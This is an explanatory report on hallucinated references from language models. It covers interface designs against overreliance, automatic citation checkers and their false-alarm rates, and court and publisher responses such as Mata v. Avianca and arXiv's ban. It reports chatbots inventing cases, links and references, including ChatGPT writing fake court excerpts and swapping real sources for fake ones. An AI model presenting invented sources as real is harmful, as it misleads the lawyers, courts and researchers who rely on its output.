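Highlighting worked much better in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), a study of car shopping. Participants had to choose which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. In the first experiment, 90 people used either an ordinary search engine or a tool based on GPT-3.5. The tool tended to get one car's cargo space wrong, giving the figure with the rear seats up instead of folded down.

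*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that people with the AI tool took an average of 1.6 minutes per decision, compared with 3.4 for those with the search engine. The two groups were about equally accurate on the easy comparisons, but on the difficult one, only 47% of people with the AI tool chose correctly, compared with 93% of those with the search engine. Nobody who received the wrong cargo figure looked it up again.

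The second experiment tested highlighting with 120 people and GPT-3. One group saw measurements highlighted in red if the model had assigned them a probability of 50% or less. A second group also saw the other measurements highlighted in green, and a control group saw no highlighting. On the difficult comparison, 26% of the control group chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colours. Accuracy on the easy comparisons was similar in all three groups, so there was no sign that highlighting made people reject good answers.

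The coloured highlighting led people to check mainly when they needed to. Among participants whose first query asked for the full comparison, 15 of 31 with highlighting asked a useful follow-up question on the difficult task, compared with 5 of 24 on the easy task before it. In the control group, 2 of 19 did so on each task.

Highlighting helped here, unlike in the experiment by Bo and colleagues, because the red measurements were often wrong and a second query could correct them. Spatharioti and colleagues arranged this by giving the model the correct measurements for everything except the first query of the difficult task. The experiment therefore shows the effect of highlighting when it marks the right words and a second query gives the correct answer. A chatbot's own probabilities are a less reliable guide to which words are wrong, and highlighting based on them did not make people more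 accurate in the medical test by Villavicencio and colleagues.

Other signals may work better than the model's probabilities. Spatharioti and colleagues cite programming research which found that highlighting the code people were likely to edit was more effective than highlighting the code the model was unsure about.

### Telling people where a system fails

A designer who cannot identify individual errors may still know which kinds of question cause them. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of sharing such knowledge with users, in a study of 225 people and a simulated AI. Participants had to spot fake hotel reviews, label satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answers, and some also saw notes describing the types of item it often got wrong and stating, for example, that it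 was only 20% accurate on them.

The results are weaker than the summary by Blanchard and colleagues suggests. People with the notes were significantly more accurate than people without AI on reviews and birds, but not on satellite images. Compared with people who had the AI without notes, they were not significantly more accurate overall on any of the three tasks.

Six types of item had notes, two in each task, and the notes clearly helped people correct the AI on only one type, pictures of two similar woodpeckers. People could tell the woodpeckers apart once they knew not to trust the AI. Knowing that the AI was unreliable did not help with short hotel reviews, probably because people could not tell which reviews were fake either.

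Cabrera and colleagues found a more consistent effect on items without a note, where people tended to follow the AI more often than the group that saw no notes, though the difference was not significant. Knowing where a system fails may make people more willing to trust it elsewhere, which would reduce underreliance.

### Which designs pass the test

The table gives changes in percentage points, compared with the same advice without the design.

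| Design | Change in overreliance | Change in underreliance | Less overreliance without more underreliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources added to an explanation (Kim and colleagues) | −6 | −2 | Yes, with good sources |
| Sources without an explanation (Kim and colleagues) | −10 | −6 | Yes, with good sources |
| Explanation without sources (Kim and colleagues) | +5 | −11 | No |
| Highlighting of likely errors (Spatharioti and colleagues) | −27 to −32 | No clear change | Yes, under favourable conditions |
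| Highlighting of low-probability words, LSAT (Bo and colleagues) | −18 | +14 | No |
| Disclaimer, LSAT (Bo and colleagues) | −12 | −5 | Yes, on weak evidence |
| Implicit answer, LSAT (Bo and colleagues) | −19 | +8 | No |
| Implicit answer, jars (Bo and colleagues) | −28 | +24 | No |
| Clicking, waiting or answering first (Buçinca and colleagues) | −16 | About +5 | Probably not |
| Notes on where the AI fails (Cabrera and colleagues) | Clear fall for one of six types | No clear change | Sometimes |
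| Question about assumptions (Ghosh and colleagues) | Fell | Not a research question | Unknown |

The car-shopping figures measure the change in wrong decisions on the comparison where the tool tended to fail. The experiments used different tasks and comparison groups, so readers can't rank the designs by the size of the figures.

Most of the designs that passed gave people some way to tell good answers from bad ones. The disclaimer passed without doing so, which is another reason to replicate its result. In their review, Blanchard and colleagues similarly found that features that made checking easier had more reliable effects than general warnings.

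A design that fails the test can still be worth using if wrong answers are common or costly. On the LSAT questions, implicit answers prevented 19 bad decisions per 100 pieces of harmful advice and caused about 8 per 100 pieces of helpful advice. They therefore prevent more bad decisions than they cause only if

**share of advice that is harmful × 19 > share of advice that is helpful × 8**

Implicit answers prevent more bad decisions than they cause only if at least 30% of the advice that contradicts the user is harmful. For highlighting, the figure is 44%. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, its user is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Only about a fifth of the advice that contradicts the user would then be harmful, so implicit answers would cause more bad decisions than they prevent. They would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did at least 1.7 times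 as much damage as rejecting a right one, which is plausible for a drug dose but not for a quiz.

### Time, satisfaction and lasting effects

Designs that slow people down delay them on right answers as well as wrong ones. If one answer in 20 is wrong, a 30-second wait after every answer adds up to ten minutes of waiting per wrong answer. If the wait lowered overreliance by 16 percentage points, as the forcing designs did on average, a user would wait about an hour for each error avoided.

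Sources added less time, and they added more of it when the answer was wrong. Without an explanation, sources added about 11 seconds to a question that Theta had answered correctly and 30 seconds to one it had answered wrongly. Kim and colleagues suggest that some people noticed a conflict between the answer and the source and took time to resolve it.

People also liked answers with sources better, and rated them better justified and more useful. The other designs were less popular. Buçinca and colleagues found that people considered the forcing designs more complex, and that when the advice was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. All three designs that Bo and colleagues tested made the advice seem less helpful, and highlighting also made it seem less accurate. Implicit answers nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice about the jars, relative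 to the time they had spent on their own estimate.

People in an experiment put up with delays because the researchers are paying them. Companies risk losing users over delays, as they do over hedged answers, so they have more reason to add links than delays. An employer or a hospital, however, could require staff to use a slower design.

It is uncertain how long any of these effects would last. The typical participant took about 10 minutes to finish the experiment by Bo and colleagues, and about 15 minutes to finish those by Kim and colleagues and by Buçinca and colleagues. Bo and colleagues expect people to start ignoring a disclaimer that appears under every answer, and suggest that it may work best for new or occasional users.

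Some effects might grow with practice instead. In the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, people given notes on the AI's weaknesses became more accurate over 30 items on the two tasks where the notes seemed to help. The effect of links may depend on what people find when they click. Someone who has opened 50 links that all supported the answer has little reason to open the next one. Highlighting only likely errors could hold people's attention for longer, because those who check would more often find something wrong.

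## Checking references automatically

In most of the interface experiments, the person still had to do the checking. A program can do part of that work, because a database search often shows whether a cited work exists. Researchers have also let chatbots call such programs, so that a model can correct its references before anyone reads them.

### How a checker works

A typical checker takes six steps:

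1. Extract the references. The program finds the reference list in a PDF and splits each entry into title, authors, year, journal and identifier.
2. Normalise the text. It converts titles to lower case, strips accents and formatting codes, and treats "BMJ: British Medical Journal" and "BMJ" as the same journal.
3. Search the indexes. It looks up the identifier or the title in databases such as Crossref, OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar and PubMed.
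4. Compare the fields. It sets the title, authors, year and journal beside those in the closest record.
5. Classify the result. Full agreement means that the work exists as cited. A matching title with the wrong authors suggests a corrupted reference, and no match anywhere suggests a fabricated one.
6. Pass doubtful cases to a person, who searches the web and the journal's own site.

Errors can occur at any step. Sakai and colleagues used a similar procedure to audit computational linguistics papers. They found that a common extraction program sometimes recovered only about ten references from a paper with 50, and that it tended to miss those on later pages.

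They compared titles with this formula:

**similarity = 1 − edits ÷ length of the longer title**

The number of edits is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one title into the other. If no title in the databases scored at least 0.9, the reference went to a person.

One paper in the audit cited "A systematic evaluation of large language models for natural", a title that Semantic Scholar had cut short. The full title continues "language generation tasks" and has 86 characters, 26 more than the shortened one. The similarity between them is 1 − 26/86, or about 0.70, so the formula would flag a real paper. But changing "tasks" to "goals" in the full title takes only four edits and gives a similarity of 0.95. An invented title this similar to a real one would pass unless the program also compared the authors and year.

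### Telling invented links from expired ones

Search-enabled models usually cite web addresses. A link can fail because the model invented it or because the page has since disappeared. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (April 2026), Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch separated these cases by looking up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old copies of web pages. They classed a link as invented if the archive had no copy of the page.

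They checked links that ten systems gave in their answers to the 100 research tasks in DeepResearch Bench. Depending on the system, 5–18% of the links were dead and 3–13% were invented. The table shows five of the ten systems.

| System | Dead links | Invented | Expired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
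| GPT-4o with search | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Expired links suggest that a system took addresses from an outdated search index, a problem that a fresher index would fix. None of the dead links from four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o, had an archived copy. These models may have written the addresses from memory, but the sample is small, with no more than about 35 dead links per model.

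The archive does not cover the whole web, and a real page that it never copied counts as invented. The researchers' claim that their rates of invention are lower bounds is therefore doubtful.

### Letting a model check its own links

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch also wrote urlhealth, an 83-line program that performs this check. They let three models call it while answering 435 questions written by experts. A model could replace a bad link and check again.

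Although the detailed results are less impressive, the paper reports that the share of dead links fell below 1% for all three models: from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Links in the final answers | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 79.3% | 88.9% | 78.0% |
| Expired | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
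| Probably invented | 0.4% | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| Unknown | 20.2% | 10.3% | 19.7% |

The 0.6% for GPT-5.1 covers only expired links. Adding the links the model probably invented brings the total to 2.4%. Adding the same two categories gives 0.5% for Claude and 0.7% for Gemini, but neither total matches the reported figure. These results are not comparable with those for the ten systems because the earlier test counted most errors as dead links, while urlhealth counts only "page not found" errors and puts the others under "unknown".

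The status of many links remains unknown because websites block or limit automated visits. The researchers opened 600 of these links from uncorrected answers in a real browser and found that 11% were dead. If the same share of unknown links in the corrected answers was dead, roughly 2–3% of the links from Claude and Gemini and 5% of those from GPT-5.1 were still dead after correction.

A model also has to act on the results. In a preliminary test, the smaller GPT-5 nano called the checker but kept proposing flagged links. Its answers still contained 48 invented links, some after as many as 14 rounds of correction.

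### Correcting the details of a reference

A reference can have a working link that opens the wrong page, or give the wrong year for a real work. Rao and Callison-Burch measured such errors in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, also from April 2026. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and lead author of each of 931 papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. All three models could search the web. For each paper, they were asked to write a complete entry in BibTeX, a file format that many researchers use to store references.

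The models got 83.6% of the details right, but only 50.9% of the entries were correct in every detail. Even this scoring was lenient, because the researchers checked only the first author's surname. Requiring every author's surname would have lowered accuracy on authors from about 91% to 80%. Most errors were omissions. The models left out 10.1% of the details and invented 1.8%.

Accuracy was 92.7% for highly cited papers, 82.0% for rarely cited ones and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. The models searched for more than 97% of the recent papers, so a failure to search does not explain the lower accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch think that a model often finds the right paper and then fills in its details from memory. They could not confirm this because the companies' interfaces do not show where each detail came from.

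To correct the entries, the researchers built clibib, a program that fetches a paper's record from publishers' data through software from the reference manager Zotero. They tried it in two ways. In the one-step version, the model searched the web, decided what to look up, called clibib and wrote the entry. In the two-step version, the model first wrote an entry using web search alone. An ordinary program then fetched the record and checked that its title was similar to the entry's, and the model revised the entry without tools. The researchers told it to copy each detail from the record and keep its own version only where the record had a gap.

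| Details correct | Web search only | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.4% | 86.7% | 92.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.9% | not possible | 94.9% |

The two-step version raised the share of fully correct entries from 50.9% to 78.3%. It also introduced errors into fewer details that had been correct, 0.8% compared with 4.8% in the one-step version.

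The researchers think that searching and revising in one step overloads the model. It has to choose among search results, pick a query, interpret the reply and write the entry, and it can ignore the record at the end. When the two tasks are separated, it only has to compare two short entries under a fixed rule.

But the comparison also favoured the two-step version because its program looked up each paper by the web address, identifier or title in the researchers' own data, while the one-step model had to find an address or identifier itself. This may explain part of the improvement, especially for details that GPT-5 had taken from the wrong paper. The one-step version corrected 15% of these and the two-step version 57%. Someone who only half-remembers a paper's title may not get the full benefit.

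Rao and Callison-Burch had also used Zotero to build their answer key, so clibib's output may have matched the key simply because both relied on Zotero. To test this, they looked separately at the three fields for which they had also consulted other databases. Accuracy rose by 9.8 points in those fields, compared with 8.0 overall, which is some evidence against the concern.

Gaps in the databases limit any such method. In the one-step version, 11% of lookups found no record, rising to 15% for recent papers and 18% for AI papers, many of which are preprints or workshop papers. An author who already has the right identifier can avoid most of these problems by downloading the publisher's record without using a language model.

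### How often checkers flag real references

A reference checker's false-alarm rate matters as much as the number of fakes it catches, because a checker that flagged every reference would catch every fake. In *Hallucination Detector* (2026), a program flagged 94 of 100 known fake references from a machine learning conference. The researchers did not test it on real references and acknowledge they cannot give a false-alarm rate.

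Badalova and Mayr tested five free checkers on 104 references that they had verified by hand, 33 of which had problems. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms, 20, but missed 15 of the references with problems. The checker with the most false alarms flagged 53 sound references. Every checker wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the sound references, though the exact rates are uncertain because all the references came from three documents.

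Many false alarms come from harmless differences. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) reports that RefChecker gave 19 warnings when run on 26 of the paper's own references, and none pointed to a real error. The warnings came from differences between a preprint and its published version, or between two names for the same conference or journal. The publisher's data can also be at fault. In *Testing Our Foundations*, the most common problem was an apparent mismatch between a reference as printed in the paper and the publisher's data for it.

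Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) assembled a larger test of 2,526 references in *HALLMARK*. Of these, 1,036 were sound, and the others included invented works and real works with wrong details. Some checkers in the table judged references from memory, while others could search.

| Checker | Faulty references caught | Sound references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier lookup only | 22% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 48% | 5% |
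| Claude Sonnet 4.6, from memory | 92% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, from memory | 91% | 70% |
| GPT-5.1, from memory | 84% | 41% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 48% |
| Rule-based program, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 4% |

With search, GPT-5.1 caught more faulty references but also raised more false alarms, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it. Suppose three databases each independently lack a random 10% of real papers. Flagging every reference missing from at least one database would wrongly flag 27% of real papers, while flagging only those missing from all three would wrongly flag 0.1%. Real databases share some gaps, especially for new papers, so checking all three would help less in practice.

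The checker in the last row avoids this problem by sending the language model only the references that a rule-based program cannot decide on. But Kim and colleagues developed that program alongside the test, and treat its results as an upper bound.

New papers cause trouble for language models as well as databases. When GPT-5.1 judged papers from 2024 and 2025 from memory, it wrongly flagged 76% of the sound ones, compared with 41% in the main test. Newer models may do better. In *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026), GPT-5.5 wrongly labelled about 5% of real references as hallucinated (50 of 1,015) and caught 90% of the hallucinated ones.

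### When fakes are rare

Even a low rate of false alarms can overwhelm the people who review them. Badalova and Mayr report that an audit by Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references among about 97.1 million that it could check, or about one in 24,000. Suppose a checker catches every fake and wrongly flags 1% of real references. Among 24,000 references, it would flag the one fake and about 240 real ones. At five minutes each, a person would spend about 20 hours reviewing false alarms for every fake.

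In general, for a checker that catches every fake,

**false alarms per fake = false-alarm rate × real references ÷ fakes**

The result depends heavily on where the references come from.

| References | Share fabricated | False alarms per fake, 1% rate | False alarms per fake, 5% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers, Topaz and colleagues' count | 0.004% | 240 | 1,200 |
| Biomedical papers, Zhao and colleagues' estimate | 0.27% | 3.7 | 18 |
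| SSRN working papers, Zhao and colleagues' estimate | 1.91% | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o's references on three mental disorders | 20% | 0.04 | 0.2 |

The figure of 240 uses the lowest of these estimates, and Topaz and colleagues probably missed many fakes. Still, most checkers tested had false-alarm rates well above 1%. At one fake in 24,000, even the rule-based program combined with Claude would raise about 900 false alarms for each fake it caught.

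Checking is much more efficient on a list that has just come from a chatbot, because fakes are common there. The author can also recognise a harmless difference faster than an editor. *Testing Our Foundations* recommends that tools explain each flag and return it to the authors before a paper goes out for review.

Large audits can work even though fake references are rare if they filter their results repeatedly, as Topaz and colleagues did. About 91% of the references their system flagged were fake, and it wrongly flagged roughly one in every 240,000 real references.

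The number of flags in a paper also helps identify papers with invalid references. Among papers in which Sakai and colleagues' software flagged a single reference, only 5% contained an invalid one. The share was 61% for papers with four flags and 100% for those with nine or more. But reviewing only papers with at least four flags would have found just 59 of the 295 affected papers, because most of those 295 had only one or two flags.

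Conferences have therefore had people review what the checkers flag. The machine learning conference ICLR (2026) reported a "significant false positive rate" for its checker, which flagged foreign-language papers whose titles the authors had translated into English. At least three people reviewed each paper with a flagged reference. At ACL, experts confirmed by hand that the works flagged in accepted papers did not exist.

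### Checking legal citations

An American legal citation names a case and gives the volume and page where the decision appears, often with the exact page that supports a point. This gives a checker more to verify than an ordinary reference does. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) built a test at Princeton from 1,000 excerpts of court briefs filed before ChatGPT's release and 300 statements that language models wrote about cases. They planted errors in half of the excerpts. The AI agents being tested could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of court decisions.

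The researchers published two sets of results for an agent running on GPT-5, the earlier in the blog post *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* and the later in the revised paper.

| Error | Caught, earlier results | Caught, revised results |
|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100% | over 80% |
| Citation belongs to a different case | 97.1% | over 80% |
| Quotation is inexact | 82.6% | 95.2% |
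| Case does not support the claim | 84.0% | 83.2% |
| Page number is wrong | 18.2% | 52.8% |

(The main text of the revised paper gives only a minimum for the first two.)

In the earlier results, the agent was best at spotting missing cases, but it later improved on misquotations and page numbers. Page numbers remained difficult because many are available only in the subscription databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. The planted misquotations replaced one or two words with synonyms, so an agent with the text of the decision can find them by comparing the wording. To spot a misstated ruling, it has to understand the decision.

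Only 40.8% of the passages that the GPT-5 agent flagged contained an error; the rest were false alarms. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 was right in 76.1% of its flags but caught only 62.8% of the errors, compared with 84.4% for GPT-5. Most real briefs presumably contain fewer errors than the test did, which would make false alarms a larger share of flags.

As in the tests of academic references, some false alarms occurred because correct citations were missing from the database. CourtListener had no record of 132 correct citations in the test. An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as false, while one running on GPT-5 flagged 25% and confirmed many of the others in other sources. Liu and colleagues argue that free access to all court decisions would help both software and people who cannot afford a subscription.

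The GPT-5 agent also found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made before ChatGPT existed. One brief cited volume 216 for a case that appears in volume 276.

### Whether the source supports the claim

A checker that only matches references to database records would accept a real article about infants with Pompe disease, even when a chatbot cites it for a claim about the late-onset form. It would also have accepted the bixonimania preprint while that was online.

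In the legal test, a database lookup can settle only whether a case exists and whether its name matches. The other checks require the text of the decision. Kim and colleagues left unsupported claims out of their test because finding them also requires the full text of the source.

Some programs compare claims with sources, but they are less reliable and need access to the source's text. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch cite one, SemanticCite, that sorts citations by how well the source supports the claim, with 84% accuracy. They also describe work by Li and colleagues (2026) on 6,350 citations that misrepresented their sources. Accuracy was almost perfect when the program could read the cited paper, but fell to between 66% and 80% when the paper was behind a paywall. A checker can often confirm from public records that a paywalled article exists, but it may not be able to read the passage that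 would expose a false claim.

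## Author disclosure, professional duties and penalties

Automatic checkers can find many faulty references, but courts and publishers still have to decide who is responsible for them. They can require writers to disclose that they used AI, and can hold them responsible for every reference, whatever tool produced it.

### Disclosing AI use and answering for errors

On 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court ruled on a brief that cited two nonexistent cases. According to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026), the lawyer admitted that she had checked too little and could not explain how the cases got there, but she denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief. The court did not establish where the cases came from. It struck them and the arguments that relied on them, and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel, because lawyers must verify the authorities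 they cite whether or not they use AI. If her only duty had been to disclose AI use, the court would first have had to determine whether she used it.

A publisher can require authors to disclose AI use and also retract work that cites nonexistent sources. *Confabulated references in the age of AI* (Fiorillo, 2026) describes a machine learning book that Springer Nature published in April 2025. About two thirds of its 46 references did not exist or were seriously inaccurate. Springer Nature requires authors to declare AI assistance, but the book contained no such declaration, and its author did not admit to using AI. The publisher retracted the book in July 2025 because it cited works that don't exist, so it did not have to prove that the author had used AI.

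Fiorillo also describes an article on wildlife disease policy whose reference list was accurate until the lead author asked ChatGPT to format and "update" it. ChatGPT replaced real sources with fake ones, including a paper dated 2026, though the article citing it was published in March 2024. The co-authors could not have disclosed this because they did not know about it, but any of them could have noticed the date.

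Cohen and Yagel (2026), in *Did you cite your sources?*, advise authors to treat a chatbot's references as suggestions, look up each one on the publisher's website or in a database such as PubMed, and confirm that it is relevant and has not been retracted. They refer authors to the publisher Frontiers and to international bodies for medical editors and publication ethics for rules on AI use.

It is hard to tell how many authors obey disclosure rules, because nobody knows how many used AI. Fiorillo mentions that the website Retraction Watch keeps a list of papers suspected of undisclosed AI use, but that list doesn't show the rate of compliance.

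Like a fixed notice under a chatbot's answers, disclosure doesn't show which references are wrong, but it could still help editors decide which papers to check. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 manuscripts. AI was used in 400 of them, and 20 of those 400 contain invented references. If a quarter of the 400 disclose their AI use, an editor who checks those 100 would expect to find five of the 20 bad manuscripts, compared with two in a random 100. The editor might find fewer than five, because authors who don't check their references may also be less likely to disclose their AI use.

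### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted cases showing that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit. His firm's research service gave him little access to federal decisions, so he used ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine".

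According to Judge Castel in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), ChatGPT first produced an argument that cited no cases. When Schwartz asked for cases, it made them up. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, read the finished document for style and signed it without looking up any of the cases. The lawyers filed it on 1 March 2023.

Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not locate most of the cases, and that the few they could locate did not support the claims. The judge could not find several of them either and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. On 25 April, the plaintiff's lawyers submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had written. One of these, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, begins as a claim over a man's death and turns into a complaint about an overbooked flight. Schwartz did not admit to the court that the cases came from ChatGPT until 25 May.

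Schwartz had searched for the full text of *Varghese* and failed to find it, but he testified that he "just never thought it could be made up." In Blanchard and colleagues' terms, he attempted verification but relied on the chatbot anyway.

Judge Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* reports that he also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge falsely named on a fake opinion. Castel based his finding of bad faith on the lawyers' evasions and false statements, and wrote that the record would look "quite different" if they had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca's reply.

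Later courts have also considered how lawyers behaved once someone noticed the errors. The examples below come from Vaquill, a company that sells legal data.

| Case | Penalty | What the lawyers did |
|---|---|---|
| *People v. Crabill* (Colorado, 2023) | Suspension for a year and a day, with 90 days served | Found the problem before a hearing, kept quiet and falsely blamed an intern |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (Oregon, 2025–2026) | $110,204 | Deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law that went with them |
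| *Fletcher v. Experian* (Fifth Circuit, 2026) | $2,500 | Did not fully accept responsibility |
| *Lnu v. Blanche* (Ninth Circuit, 2026) | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from practice before the court | Did not disclose AI use or apologise when they corrected the errors |

The Oregon figure is the largest that Vaquill found for a US case involving a lawyer. The median was $3,000, though such figures can include the other side's legal fees as well as fines.

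In *Fletcher* and *Lnu*, the judges wrote that more openness might have reduced the penalty. Disclosing an error and its source is more useful than a general statement that a lawyer used AI. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring all lawyers to certify their use of AI but decided against it. A recent state court rule quoted in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* instead requires filers to verify that the legal authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited".

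### Counting court cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains the most extensive database of court decisions involving hallucinated material. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). About two thirds are from the United States, where court records are easier to obtain.

Charlotin includes a case in the database if the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated content. He leaves out mere allegations, except for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, which he calls a judgement call. The database therefore mostly follows the court's view of whether AI was involved, and that view is often an inference. In October 2026, Vaquill counted 587 US entries involving lawyers. About four in five did not name an AI tool, with 321 listing it as "Implied"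 and 145 as "Unidentified".

An invented case in a recent brief is good evidence of AI use, but a court may leave open whether AI was used, as the Nebraska court did. Another tracker, run by Axis Intelligence, still listed the Nebraska case as an AI incident and included the lawyer's denial in the same entry.

A researcher at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society reviewed the court orders behind 117 of Charlotin's US entries in 2025 and removed one duplicate and two cases in which litigants had represented themselves. The small number of removals suggests that the entries are mostly reliable on basic facts, but the researcher did not test whether AI was the cause.

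The total is not a count of punished lawyers, because people without a lawyer account for 885 of the 1,492 US entries in Vaquill's count, and only 116 of the 587 entries involving lawyers record a professional sanction. It is not an error rate either, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without incident. Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered".

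### A company's liability for its chatbot

Unlike lawyers, who must check what they file, customers usually have no duty to check the answers a company's chatbot gives them. On 11 November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the answer linked to a page on the same site where the airline ruled out the reduction after travel. Moffatt relied on the answer and paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, but Air Canada refused a refund.

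In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024), a member of British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation through its chatbot. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that he reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He rejected this because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

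Rivers did not have to decide whether contract terms could protect Air Canada, because the airline claimed that they did but never produced them. He based the duty of care on the relationship between a business and its customer, which may not cover a general chatbot that gives someone free medical advice. The conversation took place before ChatGPT's release, and Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a language model. That would not have changed the result, because Rivers held a company responsible for all the information on its site, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

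### arXiv's one-year ban

In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what a language model had written. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, made the announcement, which 404 Media quoted. His examples of such evidence included hallucinated references and comments left behind by a model, such as an instruction to fill in a table "with the real numbers from your experiments". After the ban, arXiv will take an author's papers only if a reputable journal or conference has already accepted them.

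The penalty enforces an existing duty under arXiv's code of conduct, by which everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for its contents, "irrespective of how the contents were generated" (quoted in FlowingData, 2026). Cohen and Yagel report that some authors reacted with disbelief to being accountable for their own references.

arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a more flexible practice to CERN Courier (2026). Authors can request reinstatement after the suspension. In some cases, depending on the offence, arXiv will ask for peer-reviewed work first, but it typically lifts this restriction after three papers. Co-authors share responsibility if they agreed to appear on the paper. For a collaboration of thousands, arXiv would leave the group to identify and discipline the person who posted it.

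arXiv uses software to find suspect papers, and readers can file complaints. A moderator must then flag the violation and a section chair must confirm the evidence before arXiv imposes a penalty, according to daily.dev, a news site for programmers. Authors can appeal.

The high threshold and the appeal protect authors from false alarms, which are common with automatic checkers. But an author who copied a non-existent reference from another paper, without using AI, might argue on appeal that the penalty covers only unchecked language model output.

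The main objection is that arXiv cannot enforce the ban at scale. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, cites the estimate by Zhao and colleagues, which implies that thousands of manuscripts with hallucinated references reach arXiv every year. Staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. If they pursued only a few, he argues, authors would have little reason to check their references. Anna Abalkina, who also studies research integrity, welcomes the ban as a measure against paper mills and notes that research has many rules but few ways of enforcing them.

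STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires a video of an author explaining the work with each 2027 submission, though authors may use AI, according to its programme committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026). The video may expose authors who do not understand their own paper, but it is less likely to expose a fake reference, since someone can explain a proof well without having checked the bibliography.

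### When an invented citation is research misconduct

Resnik and Hosseini (2026) argue in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* that some authors could face more than a ban. US federal policy defines research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Fabrication means making up data or results, so an invented citation qualifies only if it counts as data.

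Most citations do not count as research data, because they give credit or background. But a federal definition of research data covers material "necessary to validate research findings", and the studies cited in a review article can fit that description. Resnik and Hosseini imagine a review of 100 articles that reports a particular drug reaction in five of them. If a chatbot invented those five, the finding is based on made-up data. They argue the same for statistical studies of the literature.

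An institution would also have to prove three things:

- The researcher departed significantly from accepted practice.
- The researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.
- The allegation is more likely true than not.

The US Public Health Service defines recklessness as "indifference to a known risk" of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Resnik and Hosseini argue that the risk of invented citations is now so well known that an author who doesn't check for them is reckless. Schwartz said in 2023 that he had never imagined ChatGPT could make up a case, but a researcher today would find that harder to claim.

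Resnik and Hosseini's argument excludes corrupted references and unsupported citations, which they regard as poor scholarship. It would not normally cover an invented citation in the introduction to a laboratory study either. They acknowledge that their reading is novel and that institutions have seldom found misconduct based on recklessness alone. They do not ask universities to search old papers for violations, partly in response to the worry that allegations would overwhelm the universities.

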